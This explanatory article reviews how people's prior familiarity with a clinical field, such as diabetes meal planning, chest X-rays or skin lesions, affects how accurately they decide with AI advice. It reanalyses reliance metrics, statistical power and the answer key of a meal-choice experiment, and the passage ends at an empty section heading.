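# Prior familiarity with a clinical domain and the accuracy of AI-supported decisions: diabetes management and other cases

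## What domain familiarity means and how AI-supported decisions are scored

People now make many medical decisions with advice from an AI system. A radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked, and a patient asks a chatbot what to eat. How much the advice helps, and how readily a person follows it when it is wrong, may depend on their domain familiarity. This is what they knew about the clinical field from training, practice or living with the condition before seeing any AI advice.

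Suppose Ruth and Owen each have to choose a meal for someone with type 2 diabetes. Ruth has cooked for a husband with the condition for ten years, while Owen has never had to think about it. Each sees photographs of two plates, and an AI recommends one. Ruth may not need the recommendation, or she may be the only one who can tell that it is bad. Owen may learn a lot from it, or he may follow it into a mistake he would not have made alone. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) gave this task to 108 people without medical expertise in diabetes.

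Type 2 diabetes stops the body from using the hormone insulin properly, so blood sugar can rise and, over time, damage nerves and blood vessels. Treatment combines diet, physical activity and medicines, according to the World Health Organization's *Diabetes* (2026). All three affect blood sugar, and *The Transition to Noncommunicable Disease*, a paper on why chronic illness is hard to manage at home, describes the patient's job as coordinating them all at once to stay within a target range. The American standards for diabetes education, *2022 National Standards for DSMES* (2022), count families and caregivers among the people who face these daily decisions, and facing them is how someone like Ruth comes to know so much.

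Ruth has no medical training, but she has a lot of domain familiarity. An orthopaedic surgeon has years of medical training and may know less than she does about how a bowl of rice affects blood sugar. Clinical studies can easily conflate training with familiarity, because everyone in them has some training. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI advice, 34 of which looked at expertise in the clinical field. Most of those defined expertise by years of experience or level of training, and who counted as an expert varied from study to study.

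Knowing a field is also different from being good at the task being studied. Ruth may know which foods to avoid and still misjudge a portion from a photograph. An amateur weightlifter who has counted protein and fat for years may pick the right plate without knowing anything about diabetes. Unaided accuracy, the share of decisions a person gets right without AI advice, measures skill at the task. Domain familiarity ought to raise this accuracy, but researchers have to check that each time. People can also misjudge their own skill. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) measures this error by subtracting the number of answers a person got right from the number they thought they got right.

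Familiarity with AI, finally, means experience of using AI systems. Chen and colleagues measured it separately from domain familiarity, asking participants how often they used AI and how well they knew type 2 diabetes and its management. A finding about one kind of familiarity does not carry over to the other. Jackson and colleagues found a small number of clinical studies on knowledge of AI. In one, this knowledge made no difference to performance, and in another it was associated with worse performance.

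### The usual experiment

The standard design comes from older research on how people use advice from other people. Psychologists call it the judge-advisor framework, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) summarises as a "judge" receiving advice from an "advisor" and deciding what to do with it. In the AI version, researchers collect cases with known answers, which they may take from an exam's answer key or, as with the meals, work out from clinical guidelines. The participant decides each case alone, then sees the AI's advice and can keep or change the first answer.

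This order is called human-first because the person records a decision before seeing the advice. An AI-first design shows the advice from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. In 20 of them, participants decided before they saw the advice. Four showed the advice alongside the case, often as one part of a larger set of experiments.

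If Owen ends up choosing the right meal and the AI recommended it, nobody can tell whether the AI changed his mind or just agreed with him unless his first decision was recorded. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) make this their main objection to earlier ways of scoring in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They also draw an ethical distinction between an AI that talks someone out of a correct answer and one that fails to correct someone who would have been wrong anyway.

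The advice also has to be wrong some of the time so that researchers can see how people respond to bad advice. Some researchers use a real system and accept whatever errors it makes. Others script the advice, as in 12 of the 45 clinical studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues. Schemmer and colleagues used a real system but controlled how often participants saw it make mistakes. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with help from a classifier that was right 86 percent of the time, but the researchers picked the 16 reviews each person saw so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. AI accuracy, the share of cases in which the AI's advice is right, was therefore 86 percent for the system overall and 50 percent on the reviews participants saw. When a paper reports a single figure for AI accuracy, it is worth checking which of the two it is.

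Some experiments record only one decision per person for each case. Researchers give advice to one group but not to another, then compare the groups' averages. This gives a fair estimate of whether the advice helps overall, but it cannot show who changed their mind or in which direction.

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, while Jackson and colleagues included only studies of health professionals. The most detailed ways of scoring reliance have therefore been used mostly with people who have little familiarity with the subject of the task, and clinical researchers have started to adopt them.

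### Scoring a hundred decisions

Suppose Owen makes 100 meal choices, each time choosing before he sees the pick of an AI that is right on 80 of them. The figures in this example are invented. For simplicity, Owen never changes his choice when the AI agrees with it.

| Owen's first choice | AI's advice | Number of decisions | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 0 |
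| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | 100 | 72 | 28 |

Owen's first choice was right 50 + 10 = 60 times, so his unaided accuracy is 60 percent. His accuracy with AI advice is 72 percent, and his gain is the difference between the two, 12 percentage points. He is still 8 points less accurate than the AI alone.

The gain comes entirely from the two middle rows, where Owen and the AI disagreed. The adoption rate covers the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, and it is the share of them in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Owen switched in 15 of 30, or 50 percent. The retention rate covers the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, and it is the share in which the person kept the right answer. Owen kept 7 of 10, or 70 percent. Schemmer and colleagues introduced both measures under the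 names relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, and someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100 percent on each. The gain follows from the two rates and the size of the two rows:

gain = (adoption rate × cases where only the AI was right) − ((1 − retention rate) × cases where only the person was right)

For Owen this is 0.5 × 30 − 0.3 × 10 = 15 − 3 = 12.

Deference is the tendency to follow AI advice whether or not it is right, so scoring it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. He and colleagues give two formulas. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Owen switched 3 + 15 = 18 times in 40 disagreements, or 45 percent. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that matched the AI's, which for Owen was 50 + 3 + 15 + 10 = 78 out of 100. Where the decision is a quantity,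 researchers use a third score, the weight of advice, which measures how far someone moves from their first estimate toward the AI's. If Owen guesses that a plate holds 40 grams of carbohydrate, the AI estimates 60 and he settles on 50, he has moved halfway.

Automation bias is narrower than deference. It covers errors that people make because they followed wrong automated advice, or because they failed to act when no prompt came. The table shows three errors of the first kind, in which Owen had chosen the right meal and then switched to the wrong one. His rate is therefore 3 in 10, which is one minus his retention rate. The ten cases in the bottom row are excluded because he had already made those mistakes before the AI gave any advice. However, the most common measure of over-reliance in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed includes such cases. It is the share of all cases of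 wrong advice in which the person's final answer agreed with the advice. On that measure Owen followed bad advice in 13 cases of 20, or 65 percent, which is more than double the 30 percent rate of errors caused by the AI's advice. Errors of omission cannot occur in this task, because the AI always recommends something. Studying them would need a different set-up, such as an app that warns of dangerous glucose readings but sometimes fails to warn when it should.

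The same arithmetic applies to a real clinical study. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians working in dermatology answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with a language model's answer and cited sources. Over the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, a gain of 11.8 points. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their adoption rate was 64.3 percent and their retention rate 64.6 percent. Chanda and colleagues interpret these rates as discriminating use of the advice, since pure automation bias would have produced a high adoption rate and a retention rate near zero. But physicians who were right when the AI was wrong still switched to a wrong answer about one time in three, which the average gain does not show.

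The retention rate is also based on little data. The physician was right and the model wrong in only 48 of the 736 decisions, about one per physician, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 51 to 78 percent. The adoption rate was based on 171 decisions. Any experiment with a reasonably good AI and reasonably good participants will have this problem, because cases where only the person is right are rare, and splitting them between familiar and unfamiliar users leaves even fewer in each group.

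### Does familiarity matter?

Suppose Ruth makes the same 100 choices with the same AI, and would get 80 right on her own. Like Owen, she switches to the AI's answer half the time when she is wrong and the AI is right, and keeps her own answer 70 percent of the time when she is right and the AI is wrong. In this scenario, the 20 cases the AI gets wrong are hard for everyone, so Ruth, like Owen, would get only 10 of them right alone.

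| | Owen | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Only the AI right at first | 30 cases | 10 cases |
| Only the person right at first | 10 cases | 10 cases |
| Adoption rate | 50% | 50% |
| Retention rate | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy with AI | 72% | 82% |
| Gain | 12 points | 2 points |
| Agreement with the AI's advice | 78% | 88% |

Familiarity can affect how accurate users are with AI, how much they gain from it, and how often they follow its wrong advice. In this example, the result is different for each. Ruth's lead in accuracy is 10 points with AI and 20 points without it. She gains much less from the AI because she had fewer mistakes for it to correct. She is equally likely to follow wrong advice.

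The agreement row shows how the last of them could be scored wrongly. Ruth agrees with the AI more often than Owen does only because she and the AI were both right more often to begin with, so her higher agreement isn't evidence of greater deference.

If Ruth never gave up a right answer because of wrong advice, her accuracy with AI would rise to 85 percent and her gain to 5 points, still less than half of Owen's. A larger gain among less familiar users therefore doesn't show which group is easier to mislead. If two groups finish level with AI, they may have started level, in which case familiarity made no difference to the task, or the advice may have closed a wide gap between them. Researchers need the groups' unaided accuracy to distinguish these cases. Statisticians call a difference between groups in the size of an effect an interaction. Here the effect is the gain and the interaction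 is 10 points, which researchers cannot detect by comparing final scores.

Few studies collect enough data to answer all three questions. Of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues, 33 measured performance with AI, 18 measured how clinicians responded to the advice, such as by agreeing or switching, and 13 separated cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong. Only those 13 could show whether clinicians familiar with a domain are safer with a faulty AI, and only if they also recorded who was familiar.

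The disagreements in the literature are easier to understand when the questions are kept separate. One view is that the least familiar users gain most, because they make the most mistakes that good advice can correct. Another is that familiarity protects against wrong advice, because people who know the field can recognise a bad recommendation and keep their own correct answer. A more sceptical view is that the usual measures of familiarity, such as job title, years of experience or self-rating, predict little about how someone will handle particular cases.

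## The diabetes meal-choice experiment

Chen and colleagues recruited 108 participants, with an average age of 37, through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They wanted to study ordinary users, so they excluded anyone with medical expertise in diabetes management. Participants earned $10.15 an hour, plus a $1 bonus if they got more than 75 percent of their choices right.

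Each participant judged 20 pairs of meal photographs, choosing the meal that would better keep blood sugar stable in a person with type 2 diabetes. In the first of three rounds, they chose alone. In the second, they saw which meal the AI recommended, with no reason given. In the third, they got extra support for judging the recommendation and could keep or change their choice.

Chen and colleagues used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, and instructed it to act as a nutritionist specialising in diabetes. Developers have since built tools for this kind of job. AJMC's *AI Reshaping Diabetes Care From Nutrition to Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes NutriBench, which uses more than 15,000 meals from 24 countries to estimate a meal's carbohydrate content from a written description.

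Chen and colleagues randomly assigned participants to six conditions, with 18 people in each. The support in the third round depended on the condition.

| Condition | Support in the third round | Reported effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text explanation | A short reason for the AI's choice, such as that one meal has fewer carbohydrates | Significant improvement |
| Visual explanation | Foods outlined and labelled in the photographs, with brief nutritional information | No significant improvement |
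| Confidence levels | A percentage for the AI's confidence, and another for the participant's | Significant improvement |
| Human feedback | Participants entered their own confidence and their guess at the AI's | No significant improvement |
| AI-driven questions | Questions about how the meals would affect blood sugar | Chen and colleagues report a fall in one place and a rise in another |
| Performance chart | A bar chart comparing the AI's past accuracy on the task with the participant's | Borderline improvement |

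In the confidence condition, Chen and colleagues estimated how likely a participant was to choose correctly by giving the model that person's 20 earlier choices, the nutritional content of the two new meals and the correct answer. An app used at home could not make the estimate this way, because nobody would have the correct answer to give it.

Before the task, participants rated their familiarity with the domain on one question, from 1 (not familiar at all) to 7 (extremely familiar). The ratings covered the whole scale and averaged 4.09. Chen and colleagues did not test participants' knowledge, and a self-rating can differ from a test score. Their questionnaire also had no question about whether participants had diabetes or looked after someone who did, so a person who chose 6 might have had Ruth's ten years of practice or might have read a few articles.

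### How people used the advice

Chen and colleagues published a table of right and wrong choices before and after the AI's advice. If the rows are the choices before the advice and the columns are the choices after it, participants' accuracy rose from 64.6 percent to 67.5 percent. The AI's accuracy was 77.5 percent. The opposite reading, in which the advice lowered accuracy from 67.5 to 64.6 percent, is unlikely because the AI was right more often than the participants.

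The gain was therefore 2.9 points. Someone who copied the AI every time would have gained 12.9. The 2,160 decisions (108 people times 20 pairs) break down like this:

| First choice | AI's advice | Decisions | Switched to the AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1,193 | Already agreed |
| Right | Wrong | 203 | 94 |
| Wrong | Right | 481 | 200 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 283 | Already agreed |

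The adoption rate was 200 out of 481, or 42 percent. Participants gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 94 of 203 cases, so the retention rate was 109 out of 203, or 54 percent. Both rates are lower than those Chanda and colleagues found for dermatology physicians, which were each about 64 percent.

When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its choice 42 percent of the time if it was right and 46 percent of the time if it was wrong. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that participants could tell good advice from bad. In the second round they had no explanation to check, so they could judge the advice only by what they knew about the food. Domain familiarity should help most in this situation, but Chen and colleagues do not break these counts down by familiarity.

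The switches in the two middle rows produced a net gain of 200 − 94 = 106 correct decisions, but the total rose by only 62. The other 44 were lost in cases where the participant and the AI had initially agreed, so some people must have abandoned a right answer that the AI had just confirmed. If participants changed their minds at random in about 5 percent of these cases, they would lose about 60 of the 1,193 right answers and correct about 14 of the 283 wrong ones, a net loss of about 46. People who are half guessing will change some of their answers in this way when they see the same two plates again.

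Some of the AI's mistakes were obvious to people with no knowledge of diabetes. One participant complained that the AI kept mentioning pizza when there was clearly none on the plate. Another said that the same kind of mistake made them want to pick the other meal.

The advice must also have been more accurate for some participants than for others, because 77.5 percent of 20 pairs is 15.5 right answers. This may be because Chen and colleagues wrote different prompts for different conditions. If so, a comparison between conditions mixes the effect of the support with the effect of better or worse advice. Chen and colleagues compared more and less familiar people within the same condition, which mostly avoids this problem.

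### The comparison by familiarity

Chen and colleagues split the participants into an unfamiliar group, who had rated themselves 4 or below, and a familiar group, who had rated themselves 5 or above. They compared the two groups' accuracy within each of the six conditions, using a t-test. They found no significant difference in any condition, and gave figures for two.

| | Text explanation | Confidence levels |
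|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar group | 69.4% (8 people) | 71.8% (11 people) |
| Familiar group | 72.5% (10 people) | 77.9% (7 people) |
| Gap | 3 points | 6 points |
| p-value | 0.398 | 0.081 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large, in either direction, if familiarity made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

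The four percentages match whole numbers of right answers over 20 pairs per person: 111 out of 160, 145 out of 200, 158 out of 220 and 109 out of 140. They therefore probably come from one round rather than an average of all three. Chen and colleagues do not say which round, but the third is most likely, since it was the only one in which the conditions received different support.

The condition names are also in some doubt. When discussing how confident and well informed people felt, Chen and colleagues attribute the highest average, 6.0 out of 7, to text explanations, but in their table it belongs to visual explanations. In the text, they also attribute a significant fall in trust to the AI-driven questions, but in a table they attribute it to the performance chart. The first column above may therefore describe the people who saw visual explanations. This would not change the result for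 familiarity, because neither condition showed a significant difference. The confidence condition has the same label throughout.

### What groups this small could show

"No significant difference" can mean that familiarity did not matter, or that the experiment was too small to show that it did. To tell which, we need to know how much accuracy varied from person to person. Chen and colleagues do not report this for the two groups, but a reader can work it out from their p-values.

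A t-test divides the gap between two groups by its standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. With 18 people, a p-value of 0.398 corresponds to a ratio of 0.87. The gap in the text condition was 3.1 points, so its standard error was 3.1 / 0.87 = 3.6 points. The standard error in turn depends on the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary:

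standard error = standard deviation × √(1/8 + 1/10)

The square root is 0.474, so the standard deviation was 3.6 / 0.474 = 7.6 points. The same steps for the confidence condition give a ratio of 1.86, a standard error of 3.2 points and a standard deviation of 6.7 points. These calculations assume a two-sided test and a similar spread of scores in both groups. Together, the two results suggest a standard deviation of about 7 points.

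With that spread and groups of 7 to 11 people, an observed gap had to be about 7 points to be statistically significant. A true gap had to be larger than that to be detected reliably, because chance often makes the observed gap smaller than the true one. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which here would have required a true gap of about 10 points, or two more right answers out of 20. If familiar participants were really 5 points more accurate, an experiment like this would have missed the difference nearly three times out of four.

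A 95 percent confidence interval is roughly the range of true gaps that fit the data. It runs from about −1 to 13 points for the 6-point gap in the confidence condition, and from about −4.5 to 11 points for the 3-point gap in the text condition. So the data are consistent with a familiarity advantage of 10 points or with none.

Chen and colleagues planned their sample size for a different purpose, calculating that 18 people per condition would be enough to detect an effect size of r = 0.60 with 80 percent power. For a comparison between two equal groups, an r of 0.60 would mean that familiarity explained 36 percent of the variation in people's scores. Few people would expect a single self-rating to explain that much. Detecting a 5-point gap with 80 percent power would require about 32 people in each group, or 64 per condition and 384 in total. A 3-point gap would require nearly 90 people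 in each group.

One test on all 108 participants, allowing for differences between the conditions, would have been far more powerful than six separate tests on 18 people each. If the two groups were roughly equal in size and the standard deviation was 7 points throughout, the single test could have detected a gap of about 4 points. Using the full ratings instead of two groups would also have helped. The split put a person who chose 4 in the same group as a person who chose 1, and in a different group from a person who chose 5. When ratings follow a bell curve, splitting them in the middle loses about as much information as discarding a third of the participants.

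Combining the two conditions with published figures gives an estimated gap of 4.7 points, with an interval from about −0.2 to 9.6. Chen and colleagues chose these two conditions as examples and may have picked ones with larger gaps, so this nearly significant result may overstate the overall gap. Including the other four conditions could bring the estimate down to zero. The 6-point gap is unremarkable on its own, because if familiarity made no difference in any condition, there would be about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one p-value as low as 0.081 in six tests.

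If each person had a 72 percent chance of getting each pair right, luck alone would give scores over 20 pairs a standard deviation of 10 points. The actual standard deviation was only 7. This happens when nearly everyone gets some pairs right and nearly everyone gets others wrong. The unfamiliar and familiar groups can't differ much on such pairs, so a test made up largely of them is a poor way to find out whether familiarity matters. Some pairs may have been hard for everyone because the expected answer was strange, which is a real possibility given how Chen and colleagues decided what counted as right.

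### Two explanations for a small difference

Chen and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that familiarity does not systematically affect accuracy in this task. They suggest that the task may have been simple enough for anyone with a general knowledge of healthy eating, or that the support may have helped people with little experience do as well as those who knew more, who may have relied on their own knowledge instead.

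The task does not look simple. Participants working alone got 64.6 percent right, or about 13 out of 20, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. A person could score 13 by knowing the answer to six pairs and guessing the other 14. If general knowledge had been enough, participants would have made far fewer than the 764 mistakes they made alone, and the AI's advice would have had few to correct.

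Familiarity may still have been of little use because the task was hard in a way that knowing about diabetes does not help with. For example, a cook may be better at judging a portion from a photograph than someone who has read a lot about insulin. Familiar and unfamiliar people would then have similar scores, but for the opposite reason to the one Chen and colleagues suggest.

Their other explanation could be true, but Chen and colleagues do not report each group's unaided accuracy, so nobody can test it. With the AI and the confidence levels, the eleven unfamiliar people reached 71.8 percent accuracy and the seven familiar people reached 77.9 percent. Suppose that people in the confidence condition had the same average unaided accuracy as everyone else, 64.6 percent. The familiar people might have started at 75 percent and the unfamiliar people at 58. The support would then have narrowed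 the gap from 17 points to 6, with the unfamiliar people gaining about 14 points and the familiar people 3. But all 18 could equally have started at 64.6 percent, in which case the unfamiliar people gained 7 points, the familiar people gained 13, and the support widened the gap.

Even if unaided accuracy were known for each group, the experiment would have been too small to compare their gains reliably. A gain is the difference between a person's aided and unaided scores, and chance affects both. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, gains vary about as much as scores do, so detecting a 5-point difference in gain would take about 32 people per group, the same number as for a 5-point difference in accuracy. A weaker correlation would require more people.

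The suggestion that familiar people relied more on their own knowledge could be tested by counting how often each group switched to the AI's choice, but Chen and colleagues did not publish those counts. Across all participants, there were 203 decisions in which the person was right and the AI wrong, fewer than two per participant. Dividing these between six conditions and two groups leaves about 17 decisions per group in each condition, too few to support a conclusion. With the conditions combined, each group would have about 100 decisions, enough to detect a difference of about 20 percentage points in how often people kept their correct choice. The existing data could therefore show whether familiarity gives strong protection against wrong advice, provided that the advice scored as wrong really was wrong.

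### The answer key

Chen and colleagues chose the right answer for each pair of meals based on where the meals' calories came from. They counted 4 kilocalories per gram of protein or carbohydrate and 9 per gram of fat. They called a meal balanced if protein supplied 20 to 32 percent of its calories and fat 20 to 35 percent. If only one meal in the pair was balanced, it was the right answer. If both or neither were balanced, the right answer was the meal with the lower share of calories from carbohydrate.

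Carbohydrate therefore only matters as a tie-breaker. Consider this pair of invented meals:

| | Meal A | Meal B |
|---|---|---|
| Calories | 600 kcal | 500 kcal |
| Carbohydrate | 75 g (50%) | 25 g (20%) |
| Protein | 33 g (22%) | 37.5 g (30%) |
| Fat | 19 g (28%) | 28 g (50%) |
| Balanced under the rule | Yes | No, because of the fat |

Meal A is the right answer, even though it has three times as much carbohydrate as Meal B. Ruth may well count carbohydrate when she cooks for her husband. If she does, she would choose Meal B and lose the point. Owen, who has never thought about any of this, might choose Meal A because it looks more like a normal dinner.

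This result follows from the rule itself. In a balanced meal, protein and fat can supply at most 32 + 35 = 67 percent of the calories, so carbohydrate must supply at least 33 percent. A meal with less carbohydrate than that can never be balanced, so it will lose to any balanced meal it is paired with.

The tie-breaker also has a problem, because it uses the share of calories from carbohydrate and ignores the size of the meal. If one balanced meal has 900 kilocalories, 40 percent of them from carbohydrate, and another has 400 kilocalories, 45 percent from carbohydrate, the first is the right answer under the rule, although it contains 90 grams of carbohydrate and the second contains 45.

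Chen and colleagues attribute the rule to recommendations from the American Diabetes Association, citing a 2016 position statement on exercise and a 2019 consensus report on nutrition. The position statement's lead author described its changes in *Key Points from the Updated Guidelines on Exercise and Diabetes* (Colberg, 2017), which covers topics such as whether people with diabetes need medical clearance before they start exercising. According to the summary in *Dietary and Nutritional Guidelines for People with Diabetes*, the association's consensus report states that there is no ideal ratio of carbohydrate, fat and protein, and that each person's should be set individually. The summary adds that most evidence shows eating less carbohydrate overall improves blood glucose.

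Current guidance is similar. The American Diabetes Association's *Facilitating Positive Health Behaviors and Well-being to Improve Health Outcomes* (2025), the chapter on nutrition and behaviour in its standards of care for 2026, states that no percentage of calories from carbohydrate, protein or fat is ideal for people with diabetes. It describes monitoring carbohydrate as a key strategy for reaching glucose goals. It gives 15 to 20 percent of calories as the usual protein recommendation for the general public, and finds no evidence that eating more or less than the recommended amount improves health. A meal with 18 percent protein would fall within that range but fail Chen and colleagues' test for balance.

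The association also encourages clinicians to talk about foods instead of nutrients, because "people eat food, not nutrients". Lentils and white bread both count as carbohydrate but have very different effects on health. The association advises choosing vegetables, whole fruit, legumes and whole grains, and limiting refined grains and sweets. The latest US dietary guidelines are also built around whole foods, according to *Clinical Implications of the 2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines for Americans*. A knowledgeable person looking at a photograph of a meal would use these distinctions, but the rule does not include them, so a plate of lentils and a plate of white bread with the same percentages would score the same.

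The rule has some merit. A low-carbohydrate meal with half its calories from fat is not obviously healthy, and the American Diabetes Association advises people to limit saturated fat. Fat and protein can also raise blood sugar after a meal, sometimes hours later. The association cites a trial in which adults with type 2 diabetes spent more time in their target glucose range on a diet with 45 percent of calories from carbohydrate, which is within the range for a balanced meal. It also finds that the benefits of very low-carbohydrate diets shrink after the first year, and warns against them for people taking certain diabetes drugs. So Meal A could be a reasonable long-term choice for many people.

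But participants had to choose the meal that would keep blood sugar stable, and the amount of carbohydrate is hard to treat as a tie-breaker for that question. Chen and colleagues justify using it by its direct effect on blood sugar after eating. Their example of a text explanation recommends a meal because it has fewer carbohydrates, "which is critical for managing blood sugar levels". A participant who applied that reason to the next pair could have been marked wrong.

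The researchers also did not give the AI the rule they used to score it. The prompts for the explanations and confidence levels told the model to consider whether the carbohydrates were simple or complex, how much fibre the meal contained and whether it had ingredients that raise blood sugar quickly, none of which is part of the rule. The prompts mentioned the balance of macronutrients, but not the ranges that defined it.

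Errors in an answer key make differences between people look smaller than they are. Suppose the key is wrong on 15 percent of pairs, regardless of who is answering. A person who picks the better meal 80 percent of the time would score 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71 percent. They lose points when they are right and the key is wrong, and gain some when both are wrong. Someone who picks the better meal 70 percent of the time would score 64 percent. The true gap of 10 points would shrink to 7, and the experiment would have needed about twice as many people to detect it. If the errors mostly lower the scores of people who count carbohydrate, and such people are more common in the familiar group, the gap would shrink further and could even reverse.

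The same errors would distort the figures for wrong advice. If an AI picks the better meal 90 percent of the time and is scored on 100 pairs with a key that is wrong on 15 of them, it would make 8.5 mistakes on the 85 pairs where the key is right. On the other 15, it would choose the better meal 13.5 times and be marked wrong each time. It would score 78 percent, almost the same as Chen and colleagues' AI, and in more than half of its recorded mistakes it would have chosen the better meal. The 15 percent is an assumption, since nobody has published a count of the pairs on which a dietitian would disagree with the rule. But an error rate that high would help to explain why participants followed "wrong" advice as often as "right" advice. Some of the 94 decisions counted as giving up a right answer may have been improvements.

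Chen and colleagues have promised to release their data and code when the paper is published. They recorded the calories, carbohydrate, protein and fat in every meal, so anyone with the data could rescore all 2,160 first choices by grams of carbohydrate, or ask dietitians to judge the 20 pairs. If the familiar participants then did clearly better than the unfamiliar ones before seeing any advice, the original result would be due more to how the study defined correct answers than to the participants.

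## The view that the least familiar users gain most

The main argument for expecting AI to help the least familiar users most also explains Owen's larger gain. Good advice helps by correcting mistakes, and people who know little about a field make more mistakes. The argument doesn't require these people to be better than others at using advice.

The room for improvement can be large. In *DermFM-Zero* (2026), Yan, Li and colleagues compared their AI model for skin conditions with 1,090 clinicians on 1,117 skin lesions. The model was right 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for general practitioners and 69.4 percent for dermatologists. If everyone had copied the model, the general practitioners would have gained about 12 percentage points and the dermatologists about 2. Clinicians with more than ten years of experience were 1.9 points more accurate than the model, so copying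 it would have made them slightly less accurate.

The view also has practical appeal. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, point out that doctors without radiology training often have to read X-rays at night and at weekends, and that many rural areas have no radiologist available outside office hours. If AI could bring these doctors close to a specialist's accuracy, patients who now get no specialist opinion would benefit.

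### Comparing specialists with other clinicians

Gaube and colleagues recruited 223 physicians in the United States and Canada. Of these, 106 were radiologists and 117 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often look at chest X-rays but have little formal training in reading them. The two groups had practised for similar lengths of time, 9.5 and 10.8 years on average.

Each physician received eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, and could accept the diagnosis or replace it. Half the X-rays were meant to have arrows pointing to the abnormality. Some physicians read that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. All the advice was correct. Gaube and colleagues left two X-rays out of the analysis, one because the patient was healthy and had no abnormality to point to, and the other because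 a technical fault had removed the arrows.

The arrows improved non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 percent (p = 0.042) and radiologists' accuracy by 3.4 percent (p = 0.12). With arrows and advice labelled as coming from an AI, non-radiologists reached 86.8 percent, nearly as high as the 88.0 percent that radiologists reached without arrows and with advice labelled as human.

The first effect was significant and the second was not, but this doesn't show that the effects differed. The p-values imply standard errors of about 2.8 and 2.2, so the difference of 2.3 between the effects has a standard error of about 3.6 and could easily be due to chance. Every physician also received a diagnosis for every X-ray, so their unaided accuracy is unknown. The experiment measured how much the arrows added to the advice, and the gain from the advice itself could have been larger or smaller.

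A smaller experiment in Taiwan did measure accuracy with and without AI. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people at one hospital to look for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can be life-threatening and is easy to miss when small. The participants rated 125 X-rays twice, first without AI and then, a month later, with the AI's markings on the image from the start.

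Each score below is an area under the curve, which is the probability that a reader rates a random X-ray with a pneumothorax higher than a random one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The AI alone scored 0.965.

| Readers (three per group) | Without AI | With AI | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.025 |
| Senior radiology trainees | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.039 |
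| Senior radiographers | 0.840 | 0.879 | 0.039 |
| Junior radiology trainees | 0.777 | 0.864 | 0.087 |
| Doctors in general postgraduate training | 0.711 | 0.832 | 0.121 |
| Junior radiographers | 0.607 | 0.837 | 0.230 |

The worse a group performed without AI, the more it improved with it. Ho and colleagues found a significantly larger benefit for junior readers than for senior ones (interaction p = 0.03). Their estimates imply that the AI roughly doubled a junior reader's odds of a correct answer and raised a senior reader's by about 40 percent. Without AI, the senior radiographers, who take X-rays but are not doctors, were about as good as fourth-year radiology trainees. So the difference between junior and senior readers is one of familiarity with chest X-rays, which people can gain without training as doctors.

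The experiment had only three people per group, so one unusual reader could change a group's score a lot. The session with AI also always came second, so anything people learned in the month between sessions was counted as help from the AI, and the juniors had the most to learn. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found 13 studies with results for individual readers. Several also showed larger benefits for less experienced readers, but many had only one reader at a given level of experience.

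Yan and colleagues found a smaller difference when they gave clinicians advice from their skin model. They recruited 16 board-certified dermatologists and 18 non-experts (dermatology trainees and generalists). Each clinician diagnosed a lesion and chose how to manage it, then saw the model's three most likely diagnoses and could change both answers.

| | Diagnosis alone | Diagnosis with AI | Right management alone | Right management with AI |
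|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 45.0% | 58.6% | 66.6% | 69.5% |
| Dermatologists | 54.9% | 64.8% | 73.6% | 75.9% |

With AI, diagnostic accuracy rose by 13.6 points among non-experts and 9.9 points among dermatologists. Yan and colleagues call this "skill-leveling" and emphasise that non-experts with AI were more accurate than dermatologists without it. But the 3.7-point difference between the gains could well be chance, since the p-value for the dermatologists' gain, 0.024, implies that this gain alone has a standard error of about 3.9 points. When deciding what to do about the lesion, non-experts with AI chose an appropriate action 69.5 percent of the time, less often than dermatologists without it.

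In a separate experiment, Yan and colleagues gave the model's advice to 30 general practitioners diagnosing photographs of 98 skin conditions. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 48.2 percent of cases, up from 26.6 percent, and the share of potentially harmful management decisions fell from 40.0 to 34.1 percent. Their low initial accuracy left a lot of room to improve. The experiment included no specialists, so it can't show whether they would have gained less.

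### A study in which the specialists did as well

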